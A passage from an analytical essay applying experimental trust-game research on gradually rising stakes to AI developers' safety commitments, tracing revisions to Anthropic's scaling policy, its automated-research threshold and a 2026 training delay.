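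Joint payoffs could range from 20 to 60 points, and each push added 2x points to a pair's total, where x is the play's stakes. Joint payoffs were highest when the second play held 60% of the stakes. A curve fitted to all the games peaks at 65%, where the stakes almost double between the plays. At the 60% split, pairs earned 12.7 points more than the minimum, and about 8.8 of those came from the first play, even though it had the smaller stakes.

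Andreoni and Samuelson explain the results with a model in which many people prefer to cooperate if their partner is likely enough to cooperate too, and people differ in how much assurance they need. If everyone were either selfish or a strict reciprocator, the selfish players would all start cooperating in the first play at the same split of the stakes. Instead, cooperation in the first play rose gradually, which fits a population with many types of player.

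Experience made players less cooperative. In the last ten rounds, 35% cooperated in the first play and 11% in the second, compared with 44% and 20% over the whole experiment. Starting small still helped, and the best share of the stakes to place in the second play was now 68%.

### When players choose the split

*Building rational cooperation on their own* (Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson, 2019) repeated the experiment but let the players choose how to divide the stakes. Both players in a pair submitted a split, and the computer picked one of the two at random. The players learned which split they would play but not who had submitted it. Two new sessions lasted 20 rounds and a third lasted 40, again with 22 subjects each.

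In rounds 1 to 6 of the 20-round sessions, on average 61% of players started large, putting more of the stakes in the first play, and 36% started small. By the last six rounds, 36% started large and 54% started small. In the 40-round session, the share of players starting small rose from 45% to 64%, and the average share of the stakes placed in the second play rose from half to about 62%.

That is close to the split that worked best. Andreoni and colleagues estimate that, in the last ten of the 20 rounds, joint payoffs were highest with 67.3% of the stakes in the second play when the computer set the split, and 62.3% when players chose it. The difference is well within the margin of error. With these splits, the stakes grow from the first play to the second by factors of about 2.1 and 1.7.

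Players also earned more when they chose the split themselves. In the last ten rounds, their joint payoffs were about 10% higher than in the original experiment. This was partly because they avoided the worst splits, but payoffs also differed at the same split. When the second play held between 40% and 60% of the stakes, pairs who chose the split earned about 19% more than pairs whose split the computer set. At more extreme splits, there was no clear difference.

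One explanation is that players learned something about each other from the choice. For example, a player who asked for 60% in the second play and saw the computer announce 50% could infer that the partner had also asked for a fairly even split. In the last ten rounds, players who learned this were 33 percentage points more likely to cooperate in the first play than players who could see that their partner had wanted something quite different. Over all 20 rounds, however, the difference was only 2 points, so the evidence for such a signal is weak. Even if the signal exists, an opportunist can ask for an even split too. Andreoni and colleagues note that their theory allows an equilibrium in which every type of player picks the same split, so players learn nothing from the choice.

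Kurzban, Rigdon and Wilson (2008), in *Incremental Approaches to Establishing Trust*, also found that people seem to prefer building trust gradually when they can. In one version of their investment game, the first player's investments had to start small and grow from step to step. In others, the investments had to shrink, could grow or shrink, or were made all at once. The results were mixed. Games with several steps generally produced more cooperation than a single investment, but this shows that repetition helps, not that the amounts have to rise.

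### A slow start against an all-or-nothing choice

In *Building trust*, Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2021) compared two versions of a trust game to measure what players lose by starting slowly. In each round of the gradual version, the sender chose no, low, medium or high trust, and the receiver then either returned the trust or defaulted. The all-or-nothing version offered only no trust or high trust. The table gives the points each side earned in the baseline games, with the sender's first.

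| Trust level | Receiver returns | Receiver defaults |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24, 15 (no choice to make) | – |
| Low | 32, 22 | 20, 42 |
| Medium | 44, 36 | 12, 72 |
| High | 56, 42 | 0, 80 |

The experiment's 684 participants were students in Vienna and Konstanz. Each relationship had a 75% chance of continuing after every round, so it lasted four rounds on average and nobody knew which round would be the last. The receiver's payoffs also shrank by a third each round. Together with the chance that the relationship would end, this made the next round worth half as much to the receiver as the current one.

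We can use these payoffs to work out when a selfish receiver should default. The receiver gets 15 without trust. Defaulting adds 27 to that at low trust, 57 at medium and 65 at high, while returning trust adds 7, 21 and 27. Suppose the sender raises trust by one level after each return and never trusts again after a default.

- At low trust, waiting for medium trust is worth 7 + 0.5 × 57, or 35.5, which is more than 27.
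- At medium trust, waiting for high trust is worth 21 + 0.5 × 65, or 53.5, which is less than 57.

The gain from defaulting more than doubles between low and medium trust but grows by only 14% between medium and high trust. So a selfish receiver cooperates at low trust and defaults at medium trust, one step before the peak. A sender can expose some of these receivers sooner by staying at low trust for longer. In one equilibrium of the baseline game, a sender repeats low trust after the first return 79% of the time. This slows the expected growth of the gain just enough to make selfish receivers indifferent between defaulting at once and waiting.

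As in the earlier all-or-nothing example, immediate high trust pays only if enough receivers are trustworthy. A sender who never trusts earns 24 a round, or 96 over the expected life of the relationship. High trust from the start is worth 224 with a receiver who always returns it and 72 with one who defaults at once. If μ is the share of trustworthy receivers, the sender breaks even when

224μ + 72(1 − μ) = 96,

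which gives μ = 15.8%. Below this threshold, a slow start can help both sides, unless trustworthy receivers are so rare that even low trust is too risky. Above the threshold, senders in the all-or-nothing game will trust immediately. Those in the gradual game may still prefer to test first, which protects them but leaves receivers with less, and for some values of μ the two sides together lose.

In every session, one of the eight receivers was a computer that always returned trust, and the senders knew this. μ was therefore at least 12.5%, and in the baseline games it reached the threshold if only 3.8% of the human receivers were trustworthy. Kartal and colleagues raised this requirement in three further pairs of games. In the second pair, senders lost more when a receiver defaulted at medium or high trust. In the third, senders gained less when receivers returned their trust. The fourth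 pair kept the third pair's payoffs and replaced three of the human receivers with computers that always defaulted.

The next table compares joint payoffs on a scale where 0 means no trust in any round and 1 means high trust and returns throughout. It leaves out the first ten relationships of each session, when participants were still learning.

| Pair of games | Trustworthy humans needed for immediate trust | Gradual version | All-or-nothing version |
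|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4% | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Costlier defaults | 15% | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Smaller gains for senders | 24% | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Smaller gains, three computers that default | 42% | 0.13 | 0.01 |

Gradualism raised joint payoffs only in the last pair. It lowered them in the baseline pair, and the differences in the other two pairs were too small to tell apart from chance. This pattern fits the threshold, since 22% of senders in the baseline all-or-nothing game refused to trust in both of the first two rounds, compared with 61% in the last pair.

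The success in the last pair is weak evidence that starting small works against partners who wait for higher stakes before defaulting. Three of the eight receivers there were machines that defaulted at the first opportunity, however small, so a small test was bound to expose them. Even with that help, senders in the gradual version only about broke even. On a scale where never trusting scores 0, they scored −0.01, compared with −0.14 in the all-or-nothing version.

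Receivers also tended to return high trust more often in the all-or-nothing version than when senders had smaller options. Kartal and colleagues suggest that frequent testing may signal distrust and discourage people who would otherwise have been honest. Alternatively, having more options may lead players to think more strategically. Neither effect appears in the theory, where a partner's type does not depend on how the trusting side treats them.

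### When partners defaulted

Kartal and colleagues recorded how receivers responded to each level of trust in the first round. The table gives the share of human receivers who defaulted.

| Pair of games | Low trust | Medium trust | High trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 41% | 71% | 76% |
| Costlier defaults | 48% | 72% | 77% |
| Smaller gains for senders | 33% | 52% | 48% |

In the fourth pair, 42% of receivers defaulted at low trust, and senders opened with medium or high trust too rarely to give a useful default rate. If all the human receivers in the baseline game had been selfish and had played the equilibrium described above, 73% would have defaulted at low trust. Far fewer did, either because they were honest or because they were waiting to default at higher stakes.

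The gap between low and medium trust gives some idea of how many receivers were waiting for higher stakes before defaulting. Including the computer, 64% of receivers in the baseline game returned low trust in the first round and 39% returned medium trust. If everyone who would return medium trust would also return low trust, then a sender who sees low trust returned can raise their estimate that the receiver would return medium trust from 39% to 61%. About four in ten of those who return low trust would still default at the next level. This is a rough calculation, since receivers may react differently to medium trust when it comes second. In a questionnaire after the experiment, though, many receivers wrote that they had copied the computer at low trust in the hope that the sender would then trust them with more.

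Most senders tested their partners much as they should in theory. In the first round, 54% to 69% chose low trust, depending on the game. Over the first two rounds, roughly half followed a path consistent with equilibrium, and these senders earned more on average than those who used the other common strategies.

The trusting side may also profit from opportunists who wait to defect, as the earlier comparison of schedules showed. Baghirov (2021), in *Gradualism in a principal-agent interaction*, tested this online. In each of three periods, an employer decided whether to hire an agent who knew more about the job. Good agents wanted what the employer wanted, while bad agents preferred one particular action whether or not it suited the job. One group played with equal stakes in all three periods, while three other groups started with small stakes that grew at different speeds. Agents had stronger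 incentives to protect their reputation when the stakes started smaller. Employers earned more in all three groups with rising stakes than in the group with equal stakes, because bad agents behaved well in the early periods to be hired again.

Partners behave differently when they know in advance which round will be the last. According to *The Trust-Building Game* (2025), trust and the rate of return both rose over a repeated game in a 2004 experiment by Cochard and colleagues, but trust often fell suddenly near the end. Kartal and colleagues cite another 2004 experiment, by Brown and colleagues, in which employers and workers met for a fixed number of periods. Successful relationships there had high wages and high effort from the beginning, rather than building up gradually. When the end is known, each period leaves less of the relationship ahead to support rising stakes.

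The centipede game measures the timing of a betrayal most directly. Two players take turns, and on each turn a player can take the larger of two stacks of money, which ends the game, or pass and let the stacks grow. If both players know which round is last and care only about money, the first player should take the larger stack immediately, by the same backward reasoning that undermines the last of Schelling's gifts. In *Trust and Uncertainty in Strategic Interaction* (2025), 16 players who knew the number of rounds took the money in about the sixth round on average, when the stacks held 24 and 6 rupees. The timing varied widely, with a standard deviation of 3.3 rounds.

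Players with higher scores on a measure of trust waited longer in these games, but not in games with a random number of rounds. With only 16 players, either result could easily be due to chance. Waiting could also reflect opportunism rather than trust, since a player who passes five times and then takes the larger stack may have planned to from the start.

### Rising stakes when nobody is tempted

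The clearest success for gradualism comes from a game that gave players no chance to profit by exploiting one another. In 2010, researchers at Renmin University in Beijing put 256 people, mostly students, into groups of four. In each period every member received 20 points and could either contribute a fixed stake or keep everything. If all four contributed, each got back twice the stake. If anyone held back, those who had contributed lost their stakes. A member who expected the other three to contribute therefore had no reason to hold back, and the only danger was that someone would lose confidence in the others.

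The researchers compared three main paths, with 18 groups on each. All three had the same high stake, usually 14 points, in periods 7 to 12.

| Stakes in periods 1 to 6 | Groups that succeeded in period 7 | Groups that succeeded in period 12 |
|---|---|---|
| High from the start | 17% | 17% |
| 2 points throughout | 33% | 33% |
| Rising from 2 to 12 points | 67% | 61% |

In the first six periods, groups with a constant low stake succeeded about as often as groups with a rising stake, around 70% of the time. When the constant stake then jumped from 2 to 14, half of the low-stake groups that had been succeeding failed. Contributions fell by only 15 percentage points, but a group failed if even one member held back. Groups that failed rarely recovered, because their members learned only that someone had held back.

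The sudden jump did harm here because it frightened people who wanted to cooperate, whereas in the trust game it gave opportunists a reason to wait. Slow growth helps with both problems, but a group's success in Beijing does not show that slow growth exposes opportunists, since there were none in that experiment.

The confidence that people built in their groups also carried over only briefly to new ones. When the researchers shuffled everyone into new groups, 86% of those from the rising path contributed in the first period, compared with 74% of the others, but the difference disappeared in the next period.

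### How far the results carry

The sums in these experiments were small. In Andreoni and Samuelson's games, a player could gain at most 10 points in a round by pulling instead of pushing, worth 60 cents at the higher of two exchange rates. The average payment was about €33 in Kartal and colleagues' experiment and about $3 in Beijing. People who keep a promise when they could gain 60 cents by breaking it might still break one for a year's income. Even within this narrow range, cooperation in Andreoni and Samuelson's second play fell as its stakes rose, so the share of honest partners in a laboratory probably overstates the share at much higher stakes.

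The stakes also grew by much less than they can outside the laboratory. The best splits in the prisoner's dilemma roughly doubled the stakes, and the gain from a default in Kartal and colleagues' games grew 2.4-fold from low to high trust. For the woman with seven credit cards, most limits rose sevenfold. In the prisoner's dilemma, almost everyone defected after a ninefold rise, but the experiment had just two plays, so it did not test whether many small steps to the same level would have worked better.

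Relationships in these experiments also lasted only minutes, so the experimenters had to create impatience artificially. Because Kartal and colleagues' receivers valued the next round at half the current one, the gain from defaulting had to grow by about 48% in the next round to make a selfish receiver wait at low trust. An opportunist who discounts the future by 10% a year would wait for much slower growth. But waiting for years has drawbacks that no student faced, such as the effort of keeping up a pretence and the risk of discovery.

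The programmed partners also simplified the senders' problem, because senders knew that at least one receiver in eight was honest and, in one pair of games, that at least three in eight were not. A lender or an employer has to estimate these shares, and the threshold calculation shows how much depends on them.

The experiments have not tested Hua and Watson's prediction that the greediest partners betray first. In each of Kartal and colleagues' games, every receiver could gain the same amount of money by defaulting at a given level of trust. A test would have to give some receivers more to gain than others, hide this from the senders, and raise the stakes over enough rounds to see when each receiver defaults.

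## AI safety commitments whose cost rises with capability

AI developers can gain more by breaking a commitment than any experimenter could offer a participant. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first safety framework in September 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones. These frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which the developer promises stronger safety measures. By the time those measures become expensive, the developer also has much more to gain by skipping them.

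### How the trust game applies to a developer

In this relationship, the public trusts the developer. Employees, customers and governments also rely on the developer's word, but the public bears most of the harm if a model helps someone build a weapon or escapes the developer's control. A developer betrays this trust if it trains or releases a model without the safeguards it promised, or if it hides that it has reached a threshold.

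The betrayal gain x is largely what the developer would have lost by keeping its promise. A company that promised to hold a model back for three months but releases it anyway gains three months of sales and keeps its place among its rivals, while one that breaks a promise to publish a report gains very little. The stakes at any moment therefore depend on which promises have come due.

A developer also benefits from keeping its commitments, because it can go on selling its current models and its reputation for safety attracts staff and customers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. As long as such benefits exceed the cost of the safeguards, untrustworthy developers are like the dishonest employee on a salary, and the greediest would betray first. If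 the safeguards come to cost more than the reputation brings in, these developers are like the con artist, and the greediest would wait longest.

The stakes rise as the models improve, and the public has little control over them. The developer has more because it decides when to train its next model, but it also has to keep up with its rivals. Revenue is a rough measure of how fast the stakes rise. According to Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), a summary of the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing, the company's revenue was $4.6 billion in all of 2025 and $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 alone, 2.4 times that of the previous quarter. If an opportunist expected the gain from betrayal to grow that much in the next quarter, it would wait, even if it valued next quarter's money at only half of today's.

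Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that growth slowed in the third quarter. Revenue is also an imperfect measure of a developer's temptation to break its promises, because the developer earns most of it while keeping them.

The trust game fits AI developers poorly in two ways. In the game, the trusting side sees a betrayal at once and is always hurt by it. But a developer can skip a safeguard without outsiders noticing, and usually nothing terrible will follow, so for developers the betrayal loss c is an expected loss from a small chance of disaster. The partner in the game can also only cooperate or betray, whereas a developer can rewrite the promise.

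A developer breaches a promise if it acts against the promise while it is in force. If it first changes the promise and then does what the old wording ruled out, it has revised the promise, and its compliance record is unaffected. The public faces the same model either way, but a revision is usually public, so employees, customers and lawmakers can respond to it, which they cannot do with a hidden breach.

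### Commitments in order of cost

Publishing reports is the least burdensome of the main commitments, and its main drawback is lost secrecy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) introduced risk reports, public assessments of its models' dangers issued every three to six months. Even this commitment has become more burdensome as the models have improved. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) required that at least 200 employees receive the unredacted reports, rather than everyone with regular clearance. Anthropic explained that some material relevant to its risk assessments was too sensitive to share more widely.

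Testing models takes staff time and can delay other work. In October 2024, Anthropic began to let six months of improvements to a model accumulate before a full assessment, instead of three, because it had found that the shorter interval forced teams to put frequent tests ahead of thorough ones. According to AI Productivity, a website about AI tools, the company also disclosed that it had completed some evaluations three days late in the first year of its safety policy. This breach was very small, and the public knows about it because Anthropic reported it.

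Security is a more expensive commitment. Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, and level 3 (ASL-3) includes protecting a model's weights, the numbers set during training, from theft. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of the policy, stressed how much effort ASL-3 had taken. A stricter standard, Security Level 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND, would protect the weights against states. Anthropic used to require this standard for more capable models. Since February 2026 it has instead recommended the standard for the whole industry, and it does not promise to meet it alone.

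Amodei wrote in November 2026 that Anthropic had accepted "costly delays to both commercial release and internal deployment". Older models stay on sale during a release delay, so the company loses only the extra revenue the new model would have brought. If a new model would have raised revenue by 10%, each week of delay would have cost about $90 million at Anthropic's mid-2026 revenue rate.

Halting training can cost the most, because it also delays every later model. Huxiu puts Anthropic's commitments for computing services and leases at more than $530 billion over the next eight to ten years. That averages between $6 billion and $8 billion every six weeks, whether or not the company trains anything. During a halt, it can still use the chips for other work, such as serving customers or refining models it has already trained. A short halt may cost less than a long delay to a release, so the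 order of the last two commitments also depends on their length.

### What happened to the promise to pause

When Anthropic announced its policy in 2023, it wrote that the system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models advanced faster than its safety procedures. This was the company's most expensive promise, and in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, Anthropic called it perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. The table traces the promise through later versions of the policy.

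| Version | Promise to pause | Exception for reckless rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pause training or delay release if safeguards are not ready | Only in an "extreme emergency" |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Do not train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards | May lower safeguards if a rival passes, or will soon pass, a threshold without equivalent ones |
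| 3.0, February 2026 | No general promise; delay only under certain conditions about rivals | Strictest measures become recommendations to the industry |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Adds that Anthropic may also pause in other cases | Unchanged |

Anthropic (2023) introduced its scaling policy as a framework "that will evolve over time". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) described the policy as a public commitment to keep risks "below acceptable levels", but made the exception for rivals much wider. Williams and Freund note that this exception made every commitment conditional in principle. The exception was in a footnote, and many readers took the promise to pause as binding.

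The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also allowed temporary measures. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready, the company would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". It could therefore carry on with substitutes for the promised safeguards if it judged them good enough.

Anthropic made smaller revisions as its models approached the thresholds. In 2023 it promised to write its ASL-4 measures before it reached ASL-3. In March 2025 it dropped a general commitment to define the tests for each level by the time it had built models at the level below, saying the commitment added needless complexity. Williams and Freund say Anthropic never clearly defined its ASL-4 standards.

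On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders, such as employees with the skill to steal a model. Eight days later it activated ASL-3 for the first time, with the release of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic gave a substantive reason for the change, saying that the main danger at that level was that many ordinary users might get help with weapons, and that few employees could steal a model. Even so, the change made the commitment easier to keep just before it first applied.

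Version 3.0 followed on 24 February 2026 and revised Anthropic's promise to pause, although no pause had yet come due. Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

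It gave two further reasons. It had come to see lists of safeguards for future models as too rigid, and the old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive measures or a pause.

Karnofsky (2026) defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that the company had always been able to revise the policy, but that people could easily get the impression it was "binding ourselves to the mast". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* cites an executive who said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

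Critics answered that other people had relied on the promise to pause. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* asks how far Anthropic broke its word and how far it benefited from people's reactions to its commitments. Someone who took a job at Anthropic because of the promise, for example, cannot get back the years they spent there. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* accepts that Anthropic's reasoning was sound and that nobody had to lie. It finds this more worrying, because the promise still "did not survive once it became a disadvantage". The article notes that Anthropic raised $30 billion at a $380 billion valuation in the same month.

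Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but came to view it more favorably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they think honesty about this is better than a promise the company would not keep. They also welcome the risk reports, though these rely largely on Anthropic's own account of itself. But they think dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, since breaking it would have drawn public scrutiny and perhaps intervention by regulators.

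They also describe a change in the starting point. Before, Anthropic began with strict safeguards and could lower them if its rivals did not match them. Now it begins with weaker ones and will strengthen them if its rivals do so or if it has a clear lead. The two rules might lead to much the same safeguards if everyone could see exactly what every developer was doing, but when the evidence about rivals is unclear, only the old rule keeps the strict safeguards in place.

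### Conditional promises at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains a similar exception, which allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that such a release would raise the level of danger in the world, so its own safeguards could do less to reduce it. Before adjusting its requirements, OpenAI must confirm that such a release has happened, announce the change publicly, and judge that the change does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

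In the 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind said that its own adoption of the framework's procedures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It presented some measures as recommendations to the whole industry, because they would do society much less good if only one company adopted them. According to Semafor, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both suggested in early 2026 that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

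Like Anthropic's 2024 policy, OpenAI's clause sets strict safeguards that the company may relax. Google DeepMind's clause resembles Anthropic's 2026 policy. Under all of them, conduct that would once have been a breach can count as compliance if a rival has behaved badly enough. A developer that wants to use such an exception has a reason to find its rivals careless, and it usually knows less about their safeguards than about its own. OpenAI's promise to stay ahead of the rival on safeguards limits how far it can lower its own in one step. But if two companies each adjusted to the other, both could still end up with much weaker safeguards than they started with.

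### Anthropic meets its threshold for automated research

In November 2026, Anthropic met its threshold for AI systems that speed up AI research. Williams and Freund describe how version 3.0 of the company's policy redefined that threshold. The old policy had a lower threshold for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher, and a higher one for a dramatic acceleration of progress. At the lower threshold, Anthropic had promised to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. Version 3.0 kept only the higher threshold and dropped that promise.

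Anthropic revised the definition again in April and in July. Under version 3.4, the company meets the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress plausibly due in large part to automation. A doubling means two normal years of progress in one. If better algorithms and more computing power normally increase a model's effective scale ninefold in a year, a doubled pace would increase it 81-fold.

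In the July revision, Anthropic also decided that progress no faster than before would not meet the threshold, even if it would have been much slower without AI tools. This is because Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors. It admitted that this had "proven difficult to operationalize".

In its August risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the private version, and Brinsa (2026) sets out the differences in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators and suggested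 that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of that date was low. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic lean towards thinking that Anthropic had not yet crossed it.

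The August report is therefore hard to call a breach. Anthropic published it as promised, and 1.97 is less than 2. But the report gave the public a more reassuring picture than Anthropic had. Such reports can become less informative even if the developer meets every deadline and says nothing false.

On the same day, METR reported a wider investigation in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times and reports that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed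 up. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's public report and Anthropic's policy that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

Anthropic's own statements changed over the same two weeks, as Zinner traces through its stock market filings:

- On 26 October it warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
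- On 2 November it added that this had already happened in the past. It also said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- On 10 November it said that it had met the threshold, on the basis of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

The day before the last of these filings, Anthropic wrote in its report on a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not think the model had met the threshold. This is compatible with the filing, because the policy counts an expected doubling as well as an observed one. Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision on Anthropic's website.

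Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to ambitious security research, logging all critical activity in its AI development, systematic checks of its models' behaviour, and external review of its reports. It does not commit Anthropic to pause, and version 3.4 promises a delay only in certain situations. In one, Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model at this level and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In another, all competitors at this level can make a strong argument that they have contained the risk of catastrophe, and Anthropic has yet to match them.

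Anthropic argued in February that a developer has a reason not to declare that it has met a threshold if doing so would place a heavy burden on it. Nine months later, after dropping the pause, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. This is what one would expect if its argument is right, and it counts in favour of the new policy, since the public now knows something it might not have learned under the old one. A critic would equally expect this of a company that admits to reaching a threshold only when little follows from it.

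### What Anthropic delayed on 30 November

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. Eleven days later, Amodei published his essay, and press accounts disagreed about what the company had put off. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported a delay to training. Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reported a delay to a model's release, and Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reported a pause in general releases. Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) referred to release in its headline but training in its text.

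The essay settles the question, because it describes separate decisions that some reporters conflated. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage on the six weeks, in which Amodei says that the company put off "the pretraining of our next model". The company moved the start from November to January, a delay of six weeks or more. Pretraining is the initial stage of training, so the model does not exist yet.

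In another passage that Johnson quotes, Amodei says that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models to improve its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect harmful requests. It had also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. Amodei did not mention a six-week period for either decision. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, confirms that models already on sale stayed on sale.

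The training delay was meant to make the model's weights more secure and to align its behaviour more closely with human intentions and values. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. According to Nolan, Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models.

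Anthropic also promised to try out a rule of waiting 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei called this a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He proposed legislating a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

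Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened and closed 15.9% higher, at $106.45.

### Good faith or a cheap gesture

On the favourable reading, Anthropic honoured its safety commitments when it had much to lose by doing so. It had just announced that its research was accelerating, and the acceleration made each week of training more valuable. Its policy did not clearly require a delay. If American developers are "rarely more than a few months apart", as Amodei writes, then Anthropic lacked the clear lead that would have triggered one of its conditional promises. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the company's prospectus that Anthropic would not slow frontier AI development on its own.

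The staff transfer supports this reading better than the delay does. Senior researchers who spend a year on security cannot spend that year making models more capable, and the company cannot recover the time. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, likewise says that the delay was only one of several sacrifices.

On the sceptical reading, the delay cost so little that an untrustworthy developer would have done the same. If the delay only moves the company's whole plan back by six weeks, a developer that discounts the future by 10% a year loses about 1.1% of the plan's present value. Even at 50% a year, the loss is below 6%. An opportunist that expected to make most of its gains later would gladly accept that loss to keep the public's trust.

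A delay matters more if the largest gains go to whichever company gets there first. A six-week delay gives up half of a three-month lead. Amodei relies on this argument when he calls six weeks "very substantial". How much ground Anthropic lost depends on what its rivals did in the meantime. RogerDearnaley writes, without giving evidence, that safety problems had forced OpenAI to slow down by a similar amount that autumn. If so, Anthropic would have lost much less ground.

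Another commenter, Archimedes, asks whether the delay interrupted anything. Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and already planned to use the time and chips to refine them. Outsiders cannot see the original training schedule, but the independent evaluators Anthropic has begun to admit, who have access similar to an employee's, could in principle check it.

The rise in the share price suggests that investors did not think the announcement was bad for the company. If announcing a delay raises the share price, an opportunist has a reason to announce one too. But a single day's trading is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay itself. Nolan reports that rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, and these may have moved the price. Investors may also have taken the essay as a sign of how strong the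 next model would be.

A third commenter, Afterimage, made the trust game's argument informally. He did not expect Amodei to defect on safety, for example by announcing a mostly fake pause, unless superintelligence was less than a few months away. Defecting earlier, he argued, would "throw away" Anthropic's trust "for very minor gains". On this view the delay was probably genuine, but it is weak evidence of what the company would do if it had more to gain by defecting.

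Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds that in its wider record Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company in the near term, and sometimes does not. Amodei still rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. The company's next decision is due in January 2027. Extending the delay would hurt Anthropic more than the first six weeks did if a rival had used those weeks to catch up.

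## What a clean record predicts and how to make waiting unprofitable

If Anthropic extends its delay in January, its record will look even better. How much that should reassure the public depends on whether an untrustworthy developer would have done the same.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 40% chance that a developer is a good type. If every bad type would have kept its promises so far while waiting for higher stakes, the chance stays at 40% however many promises the developer has kept. If half of the bad types would have defected by now, then out of every 100 developers, 40 are good and 30 are bad but still waiting, so a developer with a clean record has a 57% chance of being good. If nine in ten bad types would have defected, the chance is 87%.

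The number of kept promises matters only if some bad developers are tempted to break each one. Suppose half of the bad developers always wait for higher stakes, and each of the others has a 10% chance of breaking each promise. Ten kept promises raise the chance that the developer is good from 40% to 50%, and fifty raise it to 57%. Keeping more promises at the same stakes adds almost nothing, because nearly every developer left is either good or waiting.

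A clean record is still a good guide to whether a developer will keep its next small promise. If all the bad types are waiting for the stakes to peak, every developer will keep that promise. But there is only a 40% chance that a developer with the same record will keep its promise when the stakes peak.

To judge how many bad types are waiting to defect, an observer has to compare what a developer gave up to keep each promise with what it could expect to gain by breaking a later one. The observer therefore learns more when a developer gives up half of its lead over rivals than when it publishes a report on time.

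### What a broken promise shows

In the basic game, good types never betray, so a single breach proves that the partner is bad. Real companies can also breach by mistake, by missing a deadline or misreading their own rules. Anthropic may have done so when it finished evaluations three days late.

Carelessness weakens the evidence from a broken promise. The table gives the chance that a developer is good after it breaks one small promise, again starting from 40%. Good types break promises only through carelessness, while bad types also break some on purpose and are equally careless the rest of the time.

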